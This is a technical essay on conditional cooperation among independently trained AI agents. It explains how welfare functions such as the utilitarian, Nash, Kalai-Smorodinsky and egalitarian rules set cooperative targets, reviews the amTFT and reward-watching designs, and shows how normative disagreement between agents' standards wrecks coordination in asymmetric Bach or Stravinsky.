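# When conditional cooperators disagree about what counts as cooperation

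## Conditional cooperation and the choice of a cooperative target

A conditional cooperator is an agent that cooperates while its partner appears to cooperate, and otherwise withdraws cooperation or punishes it. Game theorists have long used the idea to explain how self-interested parties can maintain a mutually beneficial arrangement without a court or government to enforce it. Machine learning researchers have adopted it as a design for software agents that must deal with other people's agents.

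A conditional cooperator needs a cooperative target, which is the joint behaviour that it treats as cooperation and against which it judges its partner. Sometimes only one target is plausible. Often, though, several arrangements would leave both sides better off but divide the gains differently, and reasonable people disagree about which division is fair. Two agents from different builders may then pursue different but defensible targets and fail to cooperate at all.

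An agent's principal is the person or organisation that builds or deploys it to act for them. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) considers principals who train their agents separately and then let them meet, as two companies might do with automated negotiators. Commitments made separately can prevent a deal even without software. *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a 2021 working draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, uses an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a house buyer sends an agent with authority to pay at most $16,000. If the seller has meanwhile made a binding commitment to $19,000, no sale takes place, even if the two principals could have agreed on a price in person. A trained agent carries a similar commitment, but it lies in the agent's training, and neither principal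 may have written it down.

### From a labelled move to a computed target

The standard setting for conditional cooperation is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through a version in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so two self-interested players who meet once both defect and get 1 each.

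Repetition changes this, because a player can now base its moves on what its partner did earlier. Tit-for-tat, the best-known policy of this kind, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Whether this deters defection depends on the partner's patience, which game theorists measure with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, where a reward next round counts for γ times as much as the same reward now. The most tempting way to exploit tit-for-tat is to alternate between defecting and cooperating, which earns 5 in odd rounds and 0 in even ones, for a discounted total of 5/(1 − γ²). Steady cooperation earns 3/(1 − γ), which Garrido-Merchán calculates is at least as much once γ reaches 2/3. Against grim trigger, a harsher policy that defects forever after the partner's first defection, γ = 1/2 is enough to make cooperation the better choice or an equal one.

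Tit-for-tat can be this simple because the rules of the game already label each move "cooperate" or "defect", so the agent only has to copy its partner's last move. Moves in longer games have no such labels. In the Coin Game, a test environment in which a red and a blue player move around a grid and collect coins, the players cooperate by leaving coins of each other's colour alone. A single step to the left can be judged cooperative or uncooperative only as part of a longer course of play. The builder of an agent therefore has to work out which long-run joint behaviour counts as cooperation and derive from it what the partner should do at each moment. For deep-learning agents, builders do this by training a pair of cooperative policies in advance.

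Stastny and colleagues divide a conditionally cooperative strategy into policies that comply with a norm, a rule for judging whether someone has deviated from it, and policies for punishing a deviation. For tit-for-tat, all three fit in a line of code. In a longer game, the builder has to construct each part, and both judgment and punishment depend on the cooperative target. If that target is wrong, or merely different from the partner's, the agent can judge that its partner has deviated when the partner is faithfully following its own cooperative plan.

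### Policies, values and equilibria

A few definitions are needed to compare targets exactly. A policy is a rule that takes everything an agent has observed so far and returns a probability for each action it could take next. The value of a pair of policies π to player i is the discounted reward that the player can expect from it:

V_i(π) = E[ r_i(0) + γ r_i(1) + γ² r_i(2) + … ]

Here r_i(t) is the player's reward in round t, and E is the average over any randomness in the policies or the environment. Multiplying by (1 − γ) turns the total into an average per round, and all payoffs below are in that form.

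Two policies form a Nash equilibrium if neither player could raise its own value by changing only its own policy. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no alternative makes one player better off without making the other worse off, and the Pareto frontier is the set of all such outcomes. The disagreement point, d = (d₁, d₂), is what the players receive if they reach no agreement.

Researchers can test an agent in self-play, with the partner it was trained with, or in cross-play, with a partner from a separate training run. An agent with an unusual cooperative target can do well in self-play because its partner learned the same target. Only cross-play exposes the mismatch with other agents' targets.

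*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves the folk theorem for players who discount the future. If two players are sufficiently patient, they can sustain in equilibrium any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than the other could hold them down to. The threat of losing future cooperation can protect a lopsided arrangement as well as an even one, so asking for "a cooperative equilibrium" does not specify a target.

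This holds even in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues mention an equilibrium of the repeated game in which one player cooperates all the time and the other 70% of the time. With the payoffs above, the first player averages 2.1 and the second 3.6, both more than the 1 they would get from mutual defection. Garrido-Merchán finds that the payoffs can be even more unequal, with one player receiving as much as 4.327 while the other gets 1.01. Oesterheld and colleagues add that policies from different equilibria typically do not cooperate with each other. In their example, tit-for-tat would answer the 30% of defections with defections of its own.

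### Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky

The Prisoner's Dilemma has an obvious cooperative target, a payoff of 3 for each player. Stastny and colleagues use asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky as a minimal example of a game without one. Two people want to attend a concert together, but player 1 prefers Bach (B) and player 2 prefers Stravinsky (S). Each gets a payoff of zero if they go to different concerts.

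| | Player 2 plays B | Player 2 plays S |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 plays S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff. Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, neither player gains by cheating, because a player who chooses S when the partner plays B gets 0. The players only have to choose the same concert. This makes the game useful, because temptation cannot explain a failure to cooperate.

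If they play BB in a share p of the rounds and SS in the rest, player 1 averages 2 + 2p and player 2 averages 2 − p. As p runs from 0 to 1, these payoffs trace the Pareto frontier, a straight line from (2, 2) to (4, 1) along which player 1 gives up two units for every unit player 2 gains. Patient players can sustain any point on this line because each point gives both of them more than they can guarantee themselves. Player 1 can guarantee itself 4/3 by randomising between B and S, and player 2 can guarantee itself 2/3. *On the Dispensability of Public Randomization in Discounted Repeated Games* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1991) showed that they don't need a shared coin to reach the points between the two ends. For example, alternating between BB and SS gives them an average of (3, 1.5).

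A principal can choose a point using a welfare function, which scores joint outcomes from the payoffs of all players. An agent's standard is the welfare function or fairness rule it uses to select its target. Four standards recur in the literature. In the formulas, a₁ and a₂ are the players' aspirations, the most each could get from any outcome that leaves neither player below the disagreement point. The last column uses the disagreement point d = (0, 0), the payoffs from a mismatch.

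| Rule | What it selects | Choice in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | the largest V₁ + V₂ | (4, 1), always BB |
| Nash | the largest (V₁ − d₁) × (V₂ − d₂), with neither player below d | (3, 1.5), half BB and half SS |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | the frontier point where (V₁ − d₁)/(a₁ − d₁) = (V₂ − d₂)/(a₂ − d₂) | (3, 1.5), half BB and half SS |
| Egalitarian | the largest value of the smaller gain, min(V₁ − d₁, V₂ − d₂) | (2, 2), always SS |

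The sum of the payoffs is 4 + p, which is highest at p = 1, so the utilitarian rule selects BB in every round. The product of the payoffs is 4 + 2p − 2p², which reaches its maximum of 4.5 at p = 1/2 and falls to 4 at p = 0 and p = 1. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives both players the same fraction of their aspirations, which are 4 and 2, and an even split of the rounds gives each of them 75%. Player 2 never gets more than player 1 on this frontier, so the egalitarian rule maximises player 2's payoff and selects SS.

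### What each rule satisfies and gives up

Each of these rules has a justification. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, started from conditions, or axioms, that a reasonable solution ought to meet and derived the product formula from them. Nash meant the formula to describe what two highly rational bargainers of equal skill should expect to get. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, distinguishes this reading from one in which a bargaining rule is a recommendation that an arbitrator might make. A principal who builds the formula into an agent uses it as a recommendation, so the axioms matter as reasons for or against adopting it.

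| Property | Utilitarian | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | yes | yes | yes | weak form only |
| Impartiality | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Scale invariance | no | yes | yes | no |
| Contraction independence | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Individual monotonicity | no | no | yes | yes |
| Strong monotonicity | no | no | no | yes |
| Neither player below d | no | yes | yes | yes |

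Impartiality means that swapping the players' names does not change the score. The egalitarian rule satisfies only a weak form of Pareto optimality, which excludes an outcome only if both players could do better at once. The rule alone therefore ranks (2, 2) and (3, 2) equally, although the second is better for player 1 and no worse for player 2. Stastny and colleagues avoid this by applying the rule only to Pareto-optimal outcomes. The utilitarian rule does not take the disagreement point into account. If player 2 could get 1.2 without an agreement, the rule would still select BB, which gives player 2 only 1.

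Contraction independence, also called "independence of irrelevant alternatives", requires players who have settled on an outcome to keep it if some other outcomes turn out to be unavailable. Suppose the Stravinsky hall opens at most three nights in four. Half and half is still possible, and the Nash rule still selects it. But player 2's aspiration has dropped from 2 to 1.75, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule moves to (3.2, 1.4), where each player gets 80% of its aspiration. It is debatable whether this is a defect, since one could think that losing its best prospects ought to weaken player 2's claim.

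Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different set of four axioms and showed that it also leads to exactly one solution. They replaced contraction independence with individual monotonicity, which requires that a player not end up with less when the set of possible outcomes grows and the partner's aspiration stays the same. The Nash rule violates this condition in the concert game. If player 2's payoff from BB rises from 1 to 1.4 and nothing else changes, the product is largest at (4, 1.4), so player 2's payoff drops from 1.5 to 1.4 because its options improved. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, player 2's payoff rises to 1.625.

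Strong monotonicity is a stricter condition, requiring that an expansion of the options never hurt anybody. Stastny and colleagues list the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule as satisfying a condition of this kind, whereas Kıbrıs explains that the rule violates it because it responds to changes in aspirations. The concert game supports Kıbrıs's claim. If player 2's payoff from SS rises from 2 to 3, the Kalai-Smorodinsky choice becomes about (2.86, 2.14), so player 1 gets less than the original 3. The egalitarian rule gives both players 2.5, up from 2.

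For two players, anyone who accepts Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance has to choose between contraction independence and individual monotonicity, because adding each one to the first three singles out a different rule. Anyone who wants strong monotonicity has to give up scale invariance. Two principals can understand all this and still choose differently without either making a mistake.

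### Reward units and fallbacks

A principal's choice of rule does not fully determine the target. The formulas take payoffs as given numbers, and someone must still decide what a unit of reward is and what happens if the agents fail to agree.

A utility function of the kind Nash used represents one individual's preferences. Once "no cooperation" is set to zero, multiplying the function by any positive number leaves the preferences it represents unchanged. In a trained agent, the numbers come from whoever wrote the reward function. Suppose player 2's principal records every reward in units a third the size, so that the rewards are (4, 3) for BB and (2, 6) for SS. The concerts are the same, but the totals change from 5 and 4 to 7 and 8, so the utilitarian choice switches from BB to SS. The Nash rule still selects half and half, because tripling one factor triples every product and preserves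 their order. The Kalai-Smorodinsky choice doesn't change either, since that rule compares each player only with that player's own aspiration.

The same rescaling that helps player 2 under the utilitarian rule hurts it under the egalitarian one. Player 2's payoffs are now larger numbers, so equality in the new units requires BB in 80% of the rounds, which gives payoffs of (3.6, 1.2) in the old units. Kıbrıs gives a similar example, in which the European Union and a candidate country bargain over a tariff rate that the candidate wants high. Rescaling the Union's payoffs by a factor of 2 leaves the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky tariff at 1/2 but moves the egalitarian one to 2/3, in the candidate's favour. Both the egalitarian and the utilitarian rule assume that the two players' units are comparable. A principal may want to make that assumption, but then has to justify the exchange rate between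 the units.

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules choose the same point in the original game, but changing the disagreement point can make them choose differently. Suppose player 1 has another use of its evening, worth 1, while player 2's fallback is worth 0, so that d = (1, 0). (No combination of cells in the payoff matrix produces this point, so it must come from outside the game or from an assumption that players can throw utility away.) The Nash product is now (1 + 2p)(2 − p), which is largest at p = 3/4, and the Nash choice moves to (3.5, 1.25). The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule equalises (1 + 2p)/3 and (2 − p)/2, which gives p = 4/7 and payoffs of about (3.14, 1.43).

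| Rule | Original game | Player 2's units tripled (payoffs in old units) | Disagreement point (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | (4, 1) | (2, 2) | (4, 1) |
| Nash | (3, 1.5) | (3, 1.5) | (3.5, 1.25) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (3, 1.5) | (3, 1.5) | (3.14, 1.43) |
| Egalitarian | (2, 2) | (3.6, 1.2) | (2.67, 1.67) |

The game doesn't determine the right fallback either. A mismatch gives the players (0, 0), but one could also argue that their fallbacks are the amounts they can guarantee themselves, 4/3 and 2/3. With those fallbacks, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky choices happen to stay at (3, 1.5), while the egalitarian choice moves to about (2.44, 1.78). Two principals could therefore truthfully call their agents egalitarian and still have given them different targets.

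### When the choice of standard matters

The choice of standard can cause more trouble in some games than in others. Stastny and colleagues classify games with several Pareto-optimal equilibria by whether the principals rank those equilibria differently and whether the game is symmetric between the players.

| Game | Both play B | Both play S | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
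| Symmetric Bach or Stravinsky | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

In a pure coordination game, the players have identical interests. They can still fail to coordinate, for example because their communication channel is noisy. But neither principal cares which equilibrium they reach, so any convention will work and they don't need a welfare function to find one.

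A bargaining problem is a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria that the players rank differently. It is symmetric if for every attainable pair of payoffs (a, b) the reverse pair (b, a) is also attainable. In symmetric Bach or Stravinsky the players' interests conflict, but a natural solution is to toss a fair coin that both can see and go together to the concert it selects. Each then expects 2.5. Stastny and colleagues argue that every impartial welfare function recommends this solution. That slightly overstates the case for the utilitarian rule, which permits the coin toss but doesn't favour it, since BB, SS and the coin toss all have a total of 5. The coin also has to be shared, because if each player randomises privately, the only symmetric equilibrium of the one-shot game gives each an expected 1.2, as they go to different concerts more than half the time.

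The four rules also agree in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The game has uneven equilibria, such as the one in which a player cooperates 70% of the time, but it is symmetric and all four rules select mutual cooperation. An agent's target therefore doesn't depend on its standard, which is why tit-for-tat doesn't need a standard.

Players in an asymmetric bargaining problem can't use symmetry to settle on an outcome, but welfare functions can still rule some outcomes out. Stastny and colleagues give the example of a game with two equilibria, whose payoffs are (15, 10) and (1, 11). Player 2 does better in the second, but no impartial rule could rank it higher, because such a rule must score (1, 11) the same as (11, 1), and both players do better with (15, 10) than with (11, 1). In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, where the two concerts have payoffs (4, 1) and (2, 2), the same test rules out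 neither concert. Reversing (4, 1) gives (1, 4), which is worse than (2, 2) for one player and better for the other, so an impartial rule could rank either concert higher.

Stastny and colleagues use the term normative disagreement for a mismatch between the standards by which agents choose among mutually beneficial outcomes. If player 1's principal has picked the utilitarian rule and player 2's principal has picked the egalitarian one, player 1's target is BB and player 2's is SS. Each plays its part of its own target, so player 1 goes to hear Bach, player 2 goes to hear Stravinsky, and both get 0, which is less than either target would have given them.

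## Agents that define cooperation as the largest total reward

Two designs from Facebook's AI laboratory adapted tit-for-tat to games in which no move is labelled "cooperate". Both use the utilitarian rule. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) call a pair of policies cooperative if it maximises V₁ + V₂, the sum of the two players' values. They wanted an agent that begins by cooperating, resists exploitation, forgives, and gives its partner a reason to cooperate. The agent had to do this in a single game with a stranger, after training on its own.

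Lerer and Peysakhovich tested whether agents would learn conditional cooperation by playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against each other for their own rewards. The agents could remember the previous round and started as if both had just cooperated. They reliably learned to cooperate only when the researchers changed the payoffs so that cooperating was the better move whatever the partner did, which removes the dilemma. A builder who wants conditional cooperation therefore has to design it into the agents explicitly.

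### Two policies and a debit

Lerer and Peysakhovich call their design approximate Markov tit-for-tat, or amTFT. Before the game, the builder trains two pairs of policies, one selfish and one cooperative. In selfish training, each player receives its own reward. In cooperative training, each player receives the sum of both rewards, so training works as if a single agent controlled both players and tried to maximise that sum. The standard convergence guarantees therefore apply to cooperative training, which makes it easier than selfish training.

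During the game, the agent starts with its cooperative policy and checks each of its partner's actions against the one that the cooperative policy prescribes for the partner. If the agent is player 1, it computes a debit for player 2:

D = Q₂(s, a) − Q₂(s, a*)

Here s is the current state of the game, a is the action player 2 took, and a* is the prescribed action. Q₂(s, a) is the discounted reward player 2 can expect if it takes action a now and both players follow the cooperative policies from then on. The debit is therefore what player 2 gains by departing from the target once, including any later effects.

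The agent estimates the debit by simulation. It runs many copies of the game, half of them starting with the action player 2 took and half with the prescribed one, and compares player 2's average reward in the two groups. It keeps a running total W of the debits, and once W exceeds a threshold T, it plays its selfish policy for k steps. The agent chooses k so that

V₂(cooperation from now on) − V₂(k steps of punishment, then cooperation) > α × W

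where α is a number above 1. The punishment thus costs player 2 more than it gained. Afterwards the agent clears the total and returns to cooperation, whatever player 2 did in the meantime. Tit-for-tat is stricter here, since it waits for the partner to cooperate first.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, a player that defects on a cooperator gets 5 instead of 3, so the debit is 2. Each round of mutual defection then gives that player 1 instead of 3, a loss of 2. Because α is above 1, one round of punishment is too short. Two rounds are enough if α is below 1 + γ.

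Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that the partner's best reply is to cooperate whenever the agent does, provided that the partner would lose more than d*/γ if cooperation ended forever, where d* is the largest gain available from a single departure. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this means 2/(1 − γ) > 2/γ, or γ above 1/2, essentially the same patience that grim trigger requires. The proof assumes that the agent knows the policies and their values exactly, and that a partner facing punishment can do no better than play its own selfish policy until the punishment ends.

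A trained agent has only estimates, so the builder must decide how much error to tolerate. A higher T prevents false alarms but lets a partner keep small gains. A higher α deters more strongly but makes each false alarm more harmful. When Stastny and colleagues reimplemented amTFT, long simulations made the debit so noisy that agents detected defections that had not happened. The researchers switched to comparing the partner's immediate rewards from the two actions.

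### The Coins experiment

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the design in Coins, their version of the Coin Game, on a five-by-five board. A player gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but the other player loses 2 if the coin is their colour. The players' total reward therefore rises by 1 when a player takes a coin of their own colour and falls by 1 otherwise. The researchers trained 100 copies under each reward scheme. The selfish agents learned to take every coin, and the cooperative ones learned to leave their partner's coins alone.

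The researchers then matched the strategies against each other. For comparison, they included an agent modelled on grim trigger. This agent switches permanently to the selfish policy as soon as its partner takes any action other than the prescribed one.

| Strategy | Score with a copy of itself | Score against a selfish partner | Partner's score if it cooperates | Partner's score if it is selfish |
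|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperative | 68 | −56 | 68 | 109 |
| Always selfish | 2 | 2 | −56 | 2 |
| amTFT | 63 | −14 | 65 | 32 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 2 | −56 | 3 |

A partner of the always-cooperative agent earns more by taking everything, but a partner of amTFT earns about twice as much by cooperating. When Lerer and Peysakhovich trained a new selfish learner against a fixed amTFT agent, it learned to cooperate, and both earned more than two selfish agents would have.

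Grim trigger did as badly as pure selfishness, although it had the same cooperative policy as amTFT. A player can take many routes to a coin, and grim trigger treated every unexpected step as a defection. In amTFT, an unexpected step that leads to the same rewards has an expected debit of zero, so the agent can cooperate with a partner that pursues the same payoffs by different means. It has no comparable tolerance for a partner that pursues different payoffs.

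### Judging a partner by one's own reward

To compute a debit, an agent must see its partner's actions and know its partner's rewards. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, describe an agent that needs neither during play. It trains the same two policies, but then looks only at its own average reward so far and cooperates as long as this is above

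(1 − λ) ρ_CC + λ ρ_CD

where ρ_CC is the average reward the agent would get if both players cooperated, and ρ_CD is what it would get by cooperating with a selfish partner. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how lenient the agent is. At λ = 0 it expects the full cooperative reward, and as λ approaches 1 it puts up with almost complete exploitation.

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove two long-run guarantees for games in which average rewards do not depend on the starting position. If the partner cooperates, both players average what mutual cooperation would give them. If the partner keeps the agent below the threshold, the partner averages no more than it would if both players were selfish. After the agent stops cooperating, the partner can restore cooperation faster by giving the agent extra reward.

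Peysakhovich and Lerer's main test was a game called Fishery. Two agents live on opposite sides of a lake and cannot see each other. Young fish, worth 1, appear on one side and mature as they swim to the other, where they are worth 3. Cooperating means leaving the young fish for the partner. The researchers trained 50 pairs of agents under each reward scheme and drew players at random from these for games of 1,000 steps. The conditional cooperators did well with each other and kept cooperating with cooperators. They soon limited how much selfish partners could exploit them, so partners did better by cooperating.

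The method's weakness is that rewards can be misleading for a long time when luck plays a large part. Peysakhovich and Lerer showed this with a modified game of Pong, in which a player who scores gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. Partners of the reward-watching agent did 3.3 points better by cooperating than by playing selfishly. They then changed the opponent's loss to 20 points with a probability of one in ten, which keeps the expected loss at 2. Over 1,000 steps, selfish partners now did 5.7 points better than cooperative ones. Partners of amTFT still did 2.5 points better by cooperating.

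### The assumption that cooperative policies fit together

Both designs work only if the agent's idea of cooperation fits its partner's. To ensure this, both papers assume that cooperative policies are exchangeable, meaning that if (π₁, π₂) and (π₁′, π₂′) are cooperative pairs, then so is (π₁, π₂′). This is plausible in Coins, where any policy that collects only its own colour works with any other that does the same. The assumption fails in symmetric Bach or Stravinsky, where both concerts give the same total reward but the players get it only if they choose the same one.

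Lerer and Peysakhovich also require every cooperative pair to divide the total in the same way. This is a separate condition, because if each player could give points to the other at no cost, gifts would not change the total and any two cooperative policies would still form a cooperative pair, but a generous policy and a stingy one would lead to different divisions. Peysakhovich and Lerer do not state this condition for their reward-watching agent, but the agent's threshold seems to need it because the threshold contains a single figure for what the agent earns under cooperation.

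Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky satisfies both conditions. Only BB reaches the largest total, 5, so there is one cooperative outcome and one division. The conditions deal with ties between outcomes with the same total. They don't help if the partner's builder was maximising something other than the total, as in a normative disagreement.

Lerer and Peysakhovich recognised that, without these conditions, agents have a coordination problem as well as a cooperation problem. Part of the coordination problem is deciding how to split the gains from cooperation. They considered a complete answer outside their scope and expected it to depend on context. They described the sum as one possible focal point, Schelling's term for an outcome that people expect each other to choose because it stands out. They considered finding focal points automatically "far beyond the scope of this paper".

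### Why the sum seemed natural

Peysakhovich and Lerer call the sum a "natural focal point in symmetric games", which is a good argument for the games they studied. If the outcome with the largest total gives the players equal payoffs, no other outcome can have a larger product or a larger minimum. With equal disagreement payoffs, the Nash and egalitarian rules therefore select the same outcome as the utilitarian rule, and in a symmetric game the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule does too. Lerer and Peysakhovich add that research on the evolution of cooperation typically uses the same definition. But all four rules would have led to much the same play in Coins, Fishery and Pong, so the success of these experiments is no evidence that the utilitarian rule is better than the other three.

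The argument weakens when the players differ or their builders record rewards in different units. Both papers note that people also care about inequality and social norms. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest that a builder could change the target just by changing the reward used in cooperative training. This is easiest for the sum, because the players' total reward for a game can be added up step by step. A Nash product or an egalitarian minimum depends on what each player receives over the whole game, so a builder cannot split it into rewards for each step in the same way.

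Later work has often kept the sum of rewards as the measure of cooperation. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) mentions the Nash product as an alternative, but supposes that the agents agree on which welfare function would be fair and uses the sum. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) measures the collective good by the unweighted sum of rewards, which it describes as common in the literature. Later work has also kept the idea of switching between a cooperative and a selfish policy. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri (2026) has an agent learn both policies without access to its partner's rewards, and reports that one such agent can induce cooperation in ordinary learners that would otherwise defect.

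*Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (2018) addresses part of the coordination problem that the two papers set aside. It finds that self-play can produce incompatible conventions. It proposes giving the agent a small sample of how others already behave, so that training leads it to the convention in use. This requires a stable convention to exist before the agent arrives, so two companies that deploy new negotiators at the same time have none to observe.

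### What the debit measures

The debit formula includes only player 2's rewards, not player 2's reasons or even the harm done to player 1. Peysakhovich and Lerer call amTFT "intention-based" because it judges an action by its expected consequences rather than its actual outcome. They illustrate this with an experiment in which one person divides money by choosing between two dice, one that usually gives an even split and one that usually doesn't. An intention-based agent judges the choice of die and excuses bad luck. But it would judge someone who chose the uneven die out of greed the same as someone who sincerely believed that the larger share was rightfully theirs.

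A Prisoner's Dilemma with unequal players shows how this can go wrong.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 6, 2 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 7, 0 | 1, 1 |

The total reward is largest, at 8, when both players cooperate. An egalitarian would object that player 1 then gets three times as much as player 2. They would have player 2 defect in every other round while player 1 keeps cooperating, which gives average payoffs of (3, 3). Even under the Nash rule, with mutual defection as the disagreement point, player 2 defects in one round out of six.

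Suppose player 1 is an amTFT agent with the utilitarian target and player 2 follows the egalitarian one. Whenever player 2 takes its turn to defect, it gets 4 instead of 2, and player 1 records a debit of 2, just as it would if player 2 were cheating. With T at zero, α just above 1 and very patient players, player 1 then punishes for three rounds, because each round reduces player 2's reward by only 1. If player 2 defects during the punishment and then resumes its plan, the players repeat a cycle of one cooperative round, one defection and three rounds of punishment. Each player averages 1.8 per round, which is less than either player would get under either target. Stastny and colleagues observed punishment of this kind between trained agents in an asymmetric Coin Game.

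The reward-watching agent has the same difficulty. As player 1, it would expect 6 from mutual cooperation and 0 from a selfish partner. With the egalitarian partner it gets 3. It would tolerate this only if λ were above 1/2, but then it would also tolerate a partner that took just as much out of greed.

A mismatch can also produce a negative debit. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, an egalitarian player 2 that meets a utilitarian player 1 gets 0 instead of 1, so its debit is −1. Lerer and Peysakhovich did not design amTFT for games of this kind, but an amTFT agent used in one would find nothing to punish and keep going to the wrong concert.

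### Replacing the sum with an agreed welfare function

Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, treats both designs as instances of a more general scheme. The parties first choose a welfare function w, and the policies that maximise it count as cooperative. Each agent then needs a switching rule, which uses the agent's observations to decide whether the partner has defected, and a punishment policy to switch to if it has. Clifton lists the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky, egalitarian and utilitarian functions as candidates for w and points out that the two earlier papers implicitly used the utilitarian function.

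The scheme separates choosing a target from detecting defection. Clifton cites amTFT as an example of a switching rule and has the agent switch whenever the partner's action differs from the prescribed one. This simplification of amTFT matters because the grim-trigger agent in Coins detected defection the same way and scored 2, while amTFT scored 63. Under other rules in the agenda, the agent compares its own average reward with what cooperation should bring, or uses a trained model to estimate the probability that the partner is cooperating. Under all of these rules, the agent still judges the partner by the policies that maximise w.

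Clifton considers punishing the partner with a policy that holds it to the lowest possible reward, but calls permanent punishment extremely dangerous and suggests training more forgiving policies. In *Towards cooperation in learning games* (2020), Clifton and Riché later developed the scheme into a family of algorithms called learning tit-for-tat, which maximise a given welfare function and punish the partner when they detect a deviation.

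How the parties come to agree on w remains open. Clifton supposes that they can simulate the effects of different policies and bargain over which to deploy, so choosing the target becomes another bargaining problem. A separate example in the agenda shows the difficulty. Two agents want the same prize, and each can commit to carrying out a threat unless the other gives up the prize. Each could instead commit to carrying out its threat only if the other refuses a particular split. Many splits would be better for both than the original contest, so Clifton suggests selecting one with a bargaining solution such as Nash's or Kalai and Smorodinsky's. Clifton notes that this fails if the agents use different solutions, or even the same solution with slightly different payoff estimates.

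## Independently trained agents in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky

Stastny and colleagues tested what happens when conditional cooperators with different targets meet in repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky. Going to Bach together gives payoffs of (4, 1), going to Stravinsky together gives (2, 2), and a mismatch gives both players nothing. They generalised amTFT so that its cooperative policies can be trained on any welfare function the builder chooses. Some agents maximised the utilitarian sum, and others a function that penalises inequality. They also tested a learning algorithm that has no explicit welfare function.

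### A sum with a penalty for inequality

The inequity-averse welfare function starts from the sum of the players' values and subtracts a penalty for the gap between their rewards:

w = V₁ + V₂ − β × E[ |e₁(t) − e₂(t)| ]

Here e₁ and e₂ are running totals of the players' rewards in which older rewards gradually fade. Each round, a player's old total is multiplied by γλ and the latest reward is added. A higher λ makes past rewards count for longer, and a higher β increases the penalty for inequality. The penalty depends on the gap between these totals, so it is smaller when the players take turns being ahead.

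In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, player 2 is never ahead. A round of Bach gives player 1 a lead of 3, and a round of Stravinsky gives both players the same. If they go to Bach in a share p of the rounds and to Stravinsky in the rest, the average gap in a long game is 3p/(1 − γλ), so

w = 4 + p − 3βp/(1 − γλ)

This is linear in p, so the best p is 0 or 1. For small β, the function still selects Bach, like the plain sum. Once β exceeds (1 − γλ)/3, it selects Stravinsky in every round, as the egalitarian rule does.

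The two rules can differ in other games. If the choice is between (2, 2) and (5, 3), the inequity-averse function with λ = 0 and β above 2 selects (2, 2), although both players prefer (5, 3). Stastny and colleagues say they chose the utilitarian and inequity-averse functions largely for convenience, because standard reinforcement learning can maximise both. The experiment requires only that the two functions select different concerts.

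### Tit-for-tat agents with different targets

Stastny and colleagues report average payoffs over 40 training runs, with 100 rounds in each episode.

| Welfare functions | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Both utilitarian | 3.97, 1.01 | 3.87, 0.97 |
| Both inequity-averse | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.00, 2.00 |
| One of each | – | 0.00, 0.00 |

We can calculate from these payoffs how often the players chose the same concert. V₁ + 2V₂ equals 6 when they meet at either concert and 0 when they don't, so dividing it by 6 gives the share of rounds in which they met. Utilitarian agents from different runs met in about 97% of rounds, and inequity-averse agents met in all of them. Agents with different welfare functions almost never met.

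Both players get nothing whichever way the two functions are assigned. If player 1 is utilitarian and player 2 is inequity-averse, each goes to its own favourite concert, which could look like stubbornness. With the functions swapped, player 1 goes to Stravinsky and player 2 goes to Bach, so each goes to its partner's favourite.

The zeros are unsurprising, since an agent that always plays B never coordinates with one that always plays S. The experiment is still informative because amTFT monitors its partner and can change its behaviour, and this did not help the agents over 100 rounds. Separate training cannot explain the failure, because agents with the same welfare function did almost as well in cross-play as in self-play.

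That last comparison depends on a filter, however. Stastny and colleagues mention that utilitarian training sometimes produced pairs in which both agents chose Stravinsky, and that they discarded those policies. Training probably produced these pairs because an agent that tries B alone gets 0 once both usually play S, so training can get stuck at a total payoff of 4 and never find the total of 5 from Bach. A careful builder could apply the same filter, because the error shows up in self-play. Without it, even two utilitarian principals could deploy incompatible agents. If one run in ten ended at Stravinsky, 18% of pairs from different runs would aim for different outcomes.

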